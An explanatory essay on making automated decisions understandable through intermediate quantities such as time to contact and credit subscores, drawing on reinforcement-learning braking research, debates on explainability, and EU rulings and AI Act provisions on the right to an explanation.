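# Explaining automated decisions through meaningful intermediate quantities

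## What a policy is and what counts as an intermediate quantity

Banks, courts, hospitals and carmakers use automated systems that turn information into decisions, such as refusing a loan, releasing a defendant, raising a dose or braking a car. In many of these systems, a computer has learned the rule from examples or by trial and error, and the rule may consist of millions of numbers. People can see the decision but not how the system reached it. One remedy is to describe the decision in terms of something people already understand that lies between the information and the outcome, such as a risk subscore, the seconds left before two cars meet, or the likely result of a treatment.

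Three groups can use such a description, for different reasons: the affected person, whom the system makes a decision about; the operator, who uses the system or can override it; and the overseer, who audits or regulates it. How much they learn from it depends on whether the system used the quantity to reach its decision or someone worked it out afterwards.

### Policies, rewards and values

A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A bank that refuses every applicant below a fixed score has a one-line policy. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a score for them. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to brake for pedestrians in a simulator. This policy is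 small enough to show all its parts.

The *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives. Here it is fifteen numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's two coordinates relative to the car, from each of the last five readings. Most systems outside a simulator have information about only part of their situation, and what they receive is strictly called an "observation" rather than a state. The *action* is the policy's output. Every tenth of a second, the braking policy picks one of four actions: no braking, or a deceleration of 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared.

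The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each step to mark how good or bad it was. With the constants that Chae and colleagues chose, it works like this:

- Braking costs (0.001 × distance² + 0.1) × the speed lost in that step.
- Hitting the pedestrian costs a further 0.01 × speed² + 100.

Full braking slows the car by about 1 m/s in a tenth of a second. The penalty for this is about 2.5 points when the car is fifty metres from the pedestrian and about 0.2 points at ten metres. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 101 points. The designers wanted a car that neither stops for everyone on the pavement nor runs anyone over, and they chose these constants to set the trade-off between the two aims.

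A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action taken in that state. The total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the standard notation, given in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state and following the policy afterwards. The network that Chae and colleagues trained outputs a Q-value for each of four braking actions, and the car applies the action with the highest. Ten metres from a crossing pedestrian, coasting earns a slightly better immediate reward than braking but has a far lower value, because a collision follows.

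A learned policy usually gets its behaviour from rewards and values, which a written rule doesn't need, and that behaviour can be good but still hard to explain. In 10,000 simulated trials at each setting, the trained policy hit nobody when the pedestrian stepped out with more than 1.5 seconds to spare. In one run that Chae and colleagues plotted, the car began to slow about 20 metres from the pedestrian and stopped about 5 metres short. The weights of a network with five hidden layers made the car start slowing at 20 metres rather than 25, but nobody can read a reason for this from the weights.

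### One prediction, one action in a sequence

Much of the research on explanation developed around single predictions. For example, a model classifies a scan as "tumour", and the explanation shows which parts of the scan mattered. Sequential decision making, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it, adds actions to choose and rewards to maximise. Each action also changes which situation the system faces next.

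*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes an agent on a grid that must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some of the grid is covered in ice, which occasionally brings a large penalty. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer could cite a past event (it picked up the blue key earlier), a future goal (it is heading for the blue lock), or a preference (its route crosses ice because it puts speed ahead of safety). An explanation that only highlights parts of the current picture leaves out all three.

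A policy without memory computes its action only from the present state. The braking network receives about half a second of history, so earlier events can matter only through their effect on those fifteen numbers, and the future can matter only through the values the network learned in training. "It is heading for the blue lock" may be a fair summary of such a policy, or it may just be an explanation that seems natural to an onlooker. We need evidence about the policy itself to tell which.

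People also ask different questions about an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) lists four: why the agent chose the action, why it did not choose another, how the action affected the outcome, and what earlier behaviour would have led to a different choice. Saulières sorts the literature by whether it explains a single action, a particular run of actions or the whole policy. A good answer to "Why did the car brake just then?" can be useless to someone who wants to know when the car brakes in general, and vice versa.

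### A car that brakes below two seconds

Suppose a carmaker writes its braking policy by hand. The car measures the distance to the obstacle ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing, divides the distance by the speed, and brakes if the result is below 2 seconds. This result, the *time to contact*, is a forecast of the time until impact if neither the car nor the obstacle changes speed. Engineers mostly call it "time to collision", and ICAT's *AIS-185* (2026), an Indian standard for emergency braking, also defines it as distance over relative speed at any instant.

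At 30 metres, the car brakes if the closing speed is 20 m/s, which gives a time to contact of 1.5 seconds, but not if it is 14 m/s, which gives 2.1 seconds. An operator can be told the whole reason for the braking in one sentence and can check it by dividing the recorded distance by the recorded closing speed. The operator can also work out that at 30 metres the car would not have braked at any closing speed of 15 m/s or less, because the time to contact would have been at least 2 seconds. The colour of the obstacle and the weather made no difference.

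Perhaps the weather should have made a difference. The car also brakes the same way at 60 metres and 40 m/s as it does at 30 metres and 20 m/s, because the time to contact is 1.5 seconds in both cases. That time fully accounts for the brake command, but the outcomes differ. With a deceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 20 m/s and about 82 metres from 40 m/s, so if the obstacle is standing still, the slower car stops safely and the faster one crashes. Whether 2 seconds is a good threshold is a separate question, but an overseer can raise it only because the number is available to examine.

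A neural network could replace the rule, taking in camera pixels and putting out a brake command. *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach "behavior reflex" and traces it to the late 1980s, when researchers first trained a network to turn images into steering angles. NVIDIA's PilotNet also outputs steering (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*). More recently, the technology site KOCPC reported a talk in which Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described a network that turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and acceleration commands.

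Such a network might brake exactly when the two-second rule would. But it might have learned to respond to the brake lights of the car in front, which in ordinary traffic come on at about the same moments, and so fail to react to a broken-down car with its lights off. Nobody could tell this from the brake commands alone until the network met such a car. The worry is realistic, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a driving model can do well on standard benchmarks using only information about the state of its own car.

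Designs have been moving away from the extreme case of a network that maps pixels directly to braking. According to *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recent models that learn the whole task from sensors to driving increasingly keep separate internal representations of other road users, their own vehicle and the road.

### Where an intermediate quantity can stand

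An *intermediate quantity* is a value computed or inferred between input and action that a person can name and check, such as time to contact. A *concept* is an intermediate quantity with a human label, often recorded as true or false, such as "door is open" or "pedestrian is crossing". The four hundredth number in the third layer of a network also lies between input and action, but it is not an intermediate quantity until someone can say what it measures.

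**Some intermediate quantities are on the path to the decision by design.** In the two-second rule, the brake command depends on the time to contact because an engineer wrote it that way. Chen and colleagues built a learned version. Their network turns each 280-by-210-pixel image into 13 numbers, including the car's angle to the road and the distance to the car ahead in each lane. A short hand-written controller then steers and brakes using those numbers and the car's speed. Anyone can check the estimated distances against the real ones. When Chen and colleagues did this, the estimates were reliable up to about 30 metres and noisier from 30 to 60. If the car brakes too late, an investigator can find out whether the distance estimate or the controller was wrong. A quantity on the path can still mislead if it measures something other than its label, or if other information reaches the action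 by another route.

The quantity may be **inside a trained network**, where someone must find it. The pixel network may have learned to compute a time to contact, or something close to it, even though nobody designed it to. Jeon and colleagues looked for this sort of quantity in trained driving policies. They recorded the networks' internal activity and trained a simple classifier, a *linear probe*, to predict from it which of 64 grid cells a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also ran the same kind of probe on the raw input, because a forecast that can be read directly from the input would show nothing about the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the policy uses it. To test that, they altered the internal activity to correct mistaken forecasts, and the car's planned path, which they also read out with a probe, shifted.

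An intermediate quantity may appear **outside the system, in a separate account of it**. An engineer can take the radar log of a car that runs on the pixel network, work out that the time to contact was 1.5 seconds when it braked, and put that in a report. The number is correct, but the report is a *faithful explanation* only if it describes the process that produced the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that finds its way by signs showing both directions and distances. The agent follows the directions and does not use the distances. An onlooker can still use the distances to forecast how well the agent will do, so they help explain the forecast but not the behaviour.

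Mistakes of this kind also have consequences outside driving. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with its own model, found that race was important in the approximation, and inferred that race was important in COMPAS. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that this inference was wrong and that the score's dependence on race remains unclear.

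Engineers use the same quantity in several roles, so its role in a particular system is easy to misjudge. Chae and colleagues use time to contact as a simulator setting that determines when the pedestrian steps out, and they also sort their results by it. The policy does not receive time to contact as an input. A network could compute it from the speeds and positions the policy does receive, but one would have to examine the network's internals to know whether it does. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) includes time to contact in the reward, where a value below a threshold lowers the reward during training. This helps explain how the policy became cautious, but it does not show that the policy computes time to contact on the road.

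The arrangement in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) is probably the most misleading. A single network outputs both the throttle and brake command and the time to contact. It computes both from the same internal features, but it doesn't use the time to contact to compute the command. An operator who saw both on a dashboard would naturally take the time to contact as the reason for the command. The displayed time is some evidence of what the network has detected, but it could read 1.5 seconds while the car fails to brake.

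### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

This literature often uses the terms transparency, interpretability and explanation, which mean different things. *Transparency* concerns what someone discloses about a system. *Interpretability* concerns whether a person can follow how the system works. An *explanation* is an answer to somebody's question. A carmaker that publishes its two-second braking threshold and its test results is being transparent. The rule is interpretable whether or not the carmaker publishes it, because anyone who had it could follow it. "The car braked because contact was 1.5 seconds away" is an explanation. A false sentence of the same form would also be an explanation, but a bad one.

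A company could release every weight of the pixel network without helping the public understand it, or keep a one-line rule as a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues call a formula a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it private. The two cases need different remedies, since a disclosure order would reveal the secret rule but do little to explain the network.

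Mittelstadt says in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no settled definitions. He reserves "transparency" for how people design, test and govern a system, and treats how the system works as a matter of interpretability. He also reports two tests of interpretability: whether a person can understand the full set of causes of an output, and whether a well-informed person can consistently predict the outputs. These tests can give different results, since someone who has driven behind the pixel network for a year might pass the prediction test without knowing any of the causes.

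In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) equate interpretability with "intrinsic explainability", meaning that the policy itself serves as the explanation. They add that such a policy needs meaningful inputs, objects in the scene rather than pixels, which amounts to requiring intermediate quantities. Saulières calls such policies "transparent" and uses "explanation" both for them and for accounts that a separate method produces after training, though he admits that this usage is loose. Rudin and colleagues think this sort of merging is harmful because it hides the option of replacing a black box with a model that people can follow.

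The word "explanation" causes the most confusion. Many technical papers use it for a simpler model that imitates the original, such as a small decision tree fitted to the pixel network's braking. Mittelstadt regards such a model as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original. The tree might well split on a time to contact of 2 seconds, but fitting it doesn't show whether the network does anything similar.

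## Who asks for an explanation and what they do with it

How good an explanation is depends on who asked for it and what they want to do with it. When a bank's policy refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake. The bank's engineers want to know whether the policy makes that mistake often, and a regulator may want to know whether the mistake mostly affects women.

### The people who ask

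The affected person usually asks why the decision went against them and what would change it. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, break this into three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A refused borrower needs to know which quantities the policy weighed, such as debt as a share of income, what value the bank recorded for each, and what value would have been enough. The applicant can then correct the recorded debt if it is wrong. Otherwise they can pay some of it off and reapply, or argue that the bank gives debt too much weight. An applicant who is wrongly told that income was the obstacle may spend a year raising it and then be refused again for the actual reason.

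The operator needs to decide only whether to override the system this time. A doctor reviewing a suggested dose, or a driver supervising an automated car, needs a quantity to compare with what they can see for themselves. If the dashboard shows a time to contact of 1.5 seconds and the road ahead is empty, the driver has grounds to override the brakes, assuming there is time to look. An operator may overrule a correct decision because the explanation is poor, or accept a wrong one because the explanation is convincing.

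Developers use explanations to find faults that will recur. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. An engineer could find the fault directly from a log of the concept "orange light ahead", whereas a log of brake commands would show only that the car had slowed. If the explanation points to the wrong component, the engineer repairs that component and the fault remains. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) cites research on data scientists who run several explanation methods on the same model and have no reliable way to choose when the methods disagree. Some favour the method that fits their intuition, which is a poor way to find unexpected faults.

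An overseer asks whether the policy as a whole is lawful and safe, which is hard to judge from the reasons for one applicant's decision. The useful quantities are often rates, such as approval rates for men and women with similar finances. The overseer also needs to know whether the policy infers a characteristic that the bank never gave it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that shopping data can reveal age and gender, and that nobody can test for this without a record of the characteristic itself. A regulator's mistake can leave everyone under the policy exposed to discrimination, or may push the bank from a fair policy back to a worse one.

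An accident investigator works backwards from a single event. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, from projects that can't tolerate any accident, for which predicting behaviour matters more. After a collision, the investigator needs the distance, closing speed and brake command for each moment before impact, which must have been stored at the time. A doctor who wrote nothing down can still give reasons in court, even if they are unreliable, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an AI system can do this only if its designers made it keep the necessary records. If the reconstruction is wrong, a court may blame the driver for a sensor fault, and the faulty sensor stays in every other car of that model.

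O'Shaughnessy describes five ways in which governments have used explanation and transparency, each with a different reader in mind:

- United States lending law makes lenders give refused applicants the main reasons.
- Non-binding Federal Reserve guidance encourages banks to have independent staff challenge their models, and explanations give those staff something to challenge.
- Colorado's insurance law makes insurers account to the regulator for their use of outside data. An insurer can use explanations internally to help it comply.
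- A European proposal of 2022 aimed to let courts order companies to disclose evidence to people who claim that a system harmed them.
- Idaho opened the records behind pretrial risk scores to the public, mainly with defence lawyers, researchers and watchdogs in mind.

Only the lending rule requires reasons for each decision. O'Shaughnessy thinks regulators are badly placed to use the technical explanations that researchers produce. Colorado's insurance regulator oversees hundreds of companies with a small staff, and these explanations seldom give the clear yes-or-no answer that enforcement needs.

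### Questions about a policy

Miller (2019) describes everyday explanations as contrastive and selective. Someone who asks why P happened usually means "why P rather than Q?" and expects to hear about the few causes that mattered. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) draws on an earlier version of Miller's account.

The right explanation of a policy's action depends heavily on the unstated alternative the asker has in mind. Suppose a car is programmed to brake when it is less than two seconds from contact, and it starts braking 39 metres from an obstacle at a closing speed of 20 m/s. It braked rather than coasted because contact was 1.95 seconds away. It didn't brake a tenth of a second earlier because the obstacle was then 41 metres away, or 2.05 seconds from contact. Time to contact can't explain why the car braked rather than swerved,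 because the engineer who wrote the rule gave it no way to swerve.

Giving only some of the reasons for a decision keeps an explanation short enough to use, but it can also mislead. Suppose a loan applicant has high debts and a short employment history, and either would have been enough for a refusal. A letter that mentions only the debts is true, but an applicant who pays them off will still be refused because of the short employment history.

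People also ask what a policy expects to happen and what it pursues. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends this way of talking with Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. If we treat the machine as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, we can predict its moves far more easily than if we start from its circuits. Chess is an easy case because everyone knows what winning is. For a braking policy, the expectation would be a forecast, such as where the pedestrian will be in one second. The aim would be the trade-off in its rewards between unnecessary braking and collisions, at least if training worked as intended. If the designers also gave a lot of weight to a smooth ride, a passenger who assumes that safety outweighs everything else will sometimes trust the car when they shouldn't.

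To predict where the policy will fail, we need to know when its intermediate quantities go wrong, which an explanation of a single decision doesn't show. If the two-second rule used the distance estimates from Chen and colleagues' network, which are noisy beyond about 30 metres, the car would have to start braking based on noisy estimates whenever the closing speed was above 15 m/s. An operator who knows this can watch the road more closely at those speeds, and an overseer knows to test them.

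### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues think many proposals for explainable AI would require more of machines than anyone requires of people. They quote a researcher who says that lending decisions depend a good deal on the first few seconds with the applicant and on how well groomed the applicant is. A loan officer who later explains a decision may be sincere but wrong about what drove it. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment that others have used to support this claim. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

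Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation but disagree with others about the form it should take. A judge explains a sentencing decision through beliefs and aims rather than neurons, and they want explanations of machine decisions at a similar level. They object to a House of Lords committee's view that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on people's lives until it can fully explain its decisions. They argue that this would keep new methods out of the areas with the most to gain from them.

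Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the team thinks this is because we wrongly believe that we understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill doesn't dispute that people are opaque, but denies that this justifies accepting opaque machines. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they go wrong in ways that other people have learned to expect. Learned systems change quickly, come from very different data and can go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. Hill's most dramatic example is a machine that destroys humanity through some strange way of fulfilling its instructions, but a Tesla mistaking the moon for a traffic light is enough to illustrate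 the point, since we don't need to ask human drivers whether they can tell the two apart.

I'd expect this reply to carry most weight against large networks.

The argument is weak when applied to a short credit scorecard, which is more predictable than any loan officer. It also supports more testing as much as more explanation.

Peters replies instead that giving reasons changes the person who gives them. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience has committed herself to treating experience that way, and will often act accordingly next time. A separate program that fits a simple model to a network's outputs has no such effect on the network, whose next output may depend on other factors. People who hear a humanlike reason may still expect the consistency that usually comes with one. Peters claims only that such commitment sometimes makes human decisions more transparent,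 and he is criticizing opaque models with a separate explainer attached. His objection has much less force where the policy computes its action from the quantity in the explanation, as with the two-second rule, which will continue to trigger braking below two seconds.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Zerilli also requires an explanation to help people track the system's behaviour. A plausible explanation that doesn't help them predict the next decision fails that test too.

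Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one the law sets for people, which requires far less than explaining everything. They argue that society demands reasons when a decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would have some value, and there is some reason to suspect one, so a casino can't demand that a lucky roulette player explain the bet.

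### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation. Buijsman sets out their case before criticising it. London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that a hospital that gives up accuracy for explainability will miss diagnoses. Durán and Jongsma require expert knowledge to support the use of a system, as well as good test results. A program that rates criminality from photographs of faces would not meet their standard, however well it did in tests. Krishnan adds that the pattern of outcomes is enough to detect discrimination, without examining how the model works.

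If an opaque system for recommending chemotherapy doses makes half as many mistakes as an explainable one, patients have an obvious reason to prefer it. It is less clear how often anyone faces that choice, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

A system's good record doesn't help a person show that their own case was decided wrongly. If a system gets 95% of 10,000 decisions right, it gets 500 wrong, and the 95% figure doesn't show which ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues likewise say that statistics can justify or condemn a system but can't assign blame for a particular decision. Buijsman adds that people sometimes accept the facts and dispute the reasoning, which they can do only if they know what it was. A defender of accuracy could propose that a human decide appeals afresh, which works because the human then supplies the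 reasons.

Under human oversight, a person often makes the final decision after seeing the system's output, and the accuracy of that decision is what matters. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 53.9% accuracy when using a system that was 86% accurate, and 55.5% without it, because they mostly stuck to their own answers. Explanations wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, and Buijsman admits that the common kinds have done little for users so far. He also concedes that if an opaque system improves the final decisions, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate one that people can understand.

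He proposes requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the system. In one of his examples, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help. The employee can therefore give reasons for every rejection. In another, an AI system suggests tests that would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor uses the results to explain the diagnosis.

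These arrangements work only when a person has time to decide. A car that chooses a braking force ten times a second does not give its operator that time, so an explanation can do little for the operator during braking. It can still help the developer and the overseer before the car goes on the road, and the investigator after a crash.

### What explaining costs

Explaining decisions takes time and money. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They also note that the engineering work needed to build systems that explain their decisions could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

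Disclosure can also invite gaming, one of the objections to full transparency that *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines. If a lender reveals that it counts recent credit applications, borrowers may space them out without becoming any more likely to repay. The problem is smaller when the quantity is close to what the lender cares about, because a borrower who pays off debt to meet a debt limit, for example, has done what the lender wanted.

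Companies worry about trade secrets, but they can explain a decision without revealing the whole model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest testing whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the applicant's race and running the system again. If the decision changed, that would be strong evidence that race mattered. The same decision wouldn't rule it out, because the system may infer race from other inputs. Companies can also give details to a regulator in confidence, as insurers do in Colorado. O'Shaughnessy notes that the public must then rely on the regulator to find any problems.

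Explanations that persuade without informing are harder to guard against. O'Shaughnessy cites work showing that they can make a system seem robust or unbiased when it isn't. A bank that gives every refused applicant a simple reason may well get fewer complaints, whether or not the reasons are true. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that wanting an explanation may lead people who use a system to reject the best option for a worse one that is easier to defend.

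## What the law requires to be explained

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide how much of an automated decision a company must explain, and to whom. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave one of the most detailed answers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit rating company, rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If a machine alone made a significant decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

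Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. The company had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, but the court found that this didn't let her understand where her score came from. The company still told her nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already said enough.

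CK sued again, and this time the court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into the factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Viennese court feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could send false ones, so it asked the CJEU what the law required.

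### The procedure actually applied

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Its main reason was that Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and give their own point of view, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how. A company can't escape this duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

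The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet described one profile and used another, it must explain how it produced the one it used and why that result differs from the "equal weighting" result it gave CK. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough.

The Court's suggestion about different data seems to fit less well with the rest. "You would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for another year" is a counterfactual explanation, and it could be true of a short scorecard or an enormous neural network. CK would learn what would have helped, but not much about the procedure. The Court may have been willing to accept this because it focused on contesting decisions, but it said only that the national court *could* find such an explanation sufficient. Researchers have also criticised counterfactual explanations,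 partly because a single decision usually has many of them.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to whatever she would need to verify the explanation herself. She can check that the company holds her correct address, but to find out whether it used the procedure it described, she will often need an authority or a court with access to the system.

### Between the formula and the bare result

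The ruling excludes the raw formula as an explanation, and the result alone explains nothing, so a company has to provide something in between. Intermediate quantities are an obvious candidate.

Suppose a phone company's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 60 points. An applicant gets 25 points for her payment history, 20 for her level of debt and 5 for her time at her current address. Her total is 50, so the company refuses her. If the company tells her only the total, she has nothing to dispute. If it also gives her the three subtotals, and she has lived at the same address for six years, she can see that the 5 is probably a mistake. If the company adds that anyone with one to five years at an address gets 15 points, she knows that a year there would have brought her to the pass mark.

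The last two items on the expert's list, the value for each factor and the intervals, are quantities of this kind. They seem much closer than the formula to what the CJEU wants, at least when there are only a few of them.

But subtotals can also hide which data affected a decision. A company could combine address, age and sex into a factor called "stability" and tell the applicant that her stability was low. That explanation would be short and readable, but she still wouldn't know which personal data had counted against her. The Court expressly requires that she be told this, so the company would also have to tell her what went into the factor.

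The subtotals must also come from the system that made the decision, since a scorecard that only imitates an opaque network isn't the procedure the company applied. Many credit models have usable subscores. The ruling doesn't require companies to choose one of these, but it makes them responsible for explaining whichever model they use, however complicated.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet originally argued that it couldn't explain more without giving away its method. The CJEU ruled that a company can't decide this for itself. If it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

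An Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law forbids such a rule because each case must be weighed separately. According to the GDPR's introductory text, protecting secrets should also not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

This helps detect false explanations, since a judge who sees the real calculation can compare it with what the company told the customer. It does little for people who never reach court. In a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract, CK had a final judgment in her favour in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

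### When a score is itself a decision

CK's case had to wait while the Court dealt with the more basic question of whether credit agencies make decisions at all. An agency supplies a number, and a bank or phone operator decides what to do with it.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the elements of the calculation or their weights, and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

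Article 22 applies to a "decision" that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA's score was automated. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It found the effects significant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. When a client "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

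The Court was also worried that the applicant might be unable to get a useful explanation. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, she could demand an explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but would have no duty to tell her. Treating the score as a decision gives the agency that duty. It also subjects the score to Article 22, which prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

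A credit score is an intermediate quantity in the bank's decision, so companies can't avoid these duties by splitting a decision into stages handled by different firms. But this reasoning depends on how the score is used. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks use it. A subscore that makes up a tenth of a final score would probably not count as a decision, because nobody draws strongly on it alone. And if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, Article 22 may not apply to the score either.

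### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or decide on access to public benefits. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

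- **Article 13** is about what the provider owes the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, how to make sense of its results.
- **Article 14** is about human oversight. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and disregard or override its output. The deployer has to give this job to people with the necessary competence and authority.
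- **Article 86** is about what the deployer owes the affected person. Someone who suffers a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 therefore applies even when a person made the final decision. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the provider doesn't answer requests from affected people but must give the deployer what it needs to answer them. When a refused borrower asks the bank what role the score played, the bank's answer depends on the instructions that came with the software. If those instructions explain only the final score, the bank will struggle to say more.

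The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except for safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic management and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. The phrase "the main elements of the decision" is vague and doesn't clearly include the value of each factor.

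### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027.

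Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Chapter IX among the exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

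Formally, people have had this right since August 2026, but it may be of little practical use yet. The rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Even if the borrower is right, the bank would have to write its explanation before the software company has any duty under Article 13 to help it.

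Another amendment could matter for longer. Under the new Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market, so a bank that bought its copy in 2029 might be exempt too. Courts have some ground for reading the exemption more narrowly, because the lawmakers' stated reasons concern the burden on providers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

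None of this helps someone hit by an automated car. EU vehicle-safety law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by that section, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. Any rule on the braking system's records or explanations would have to come from vehicle law.

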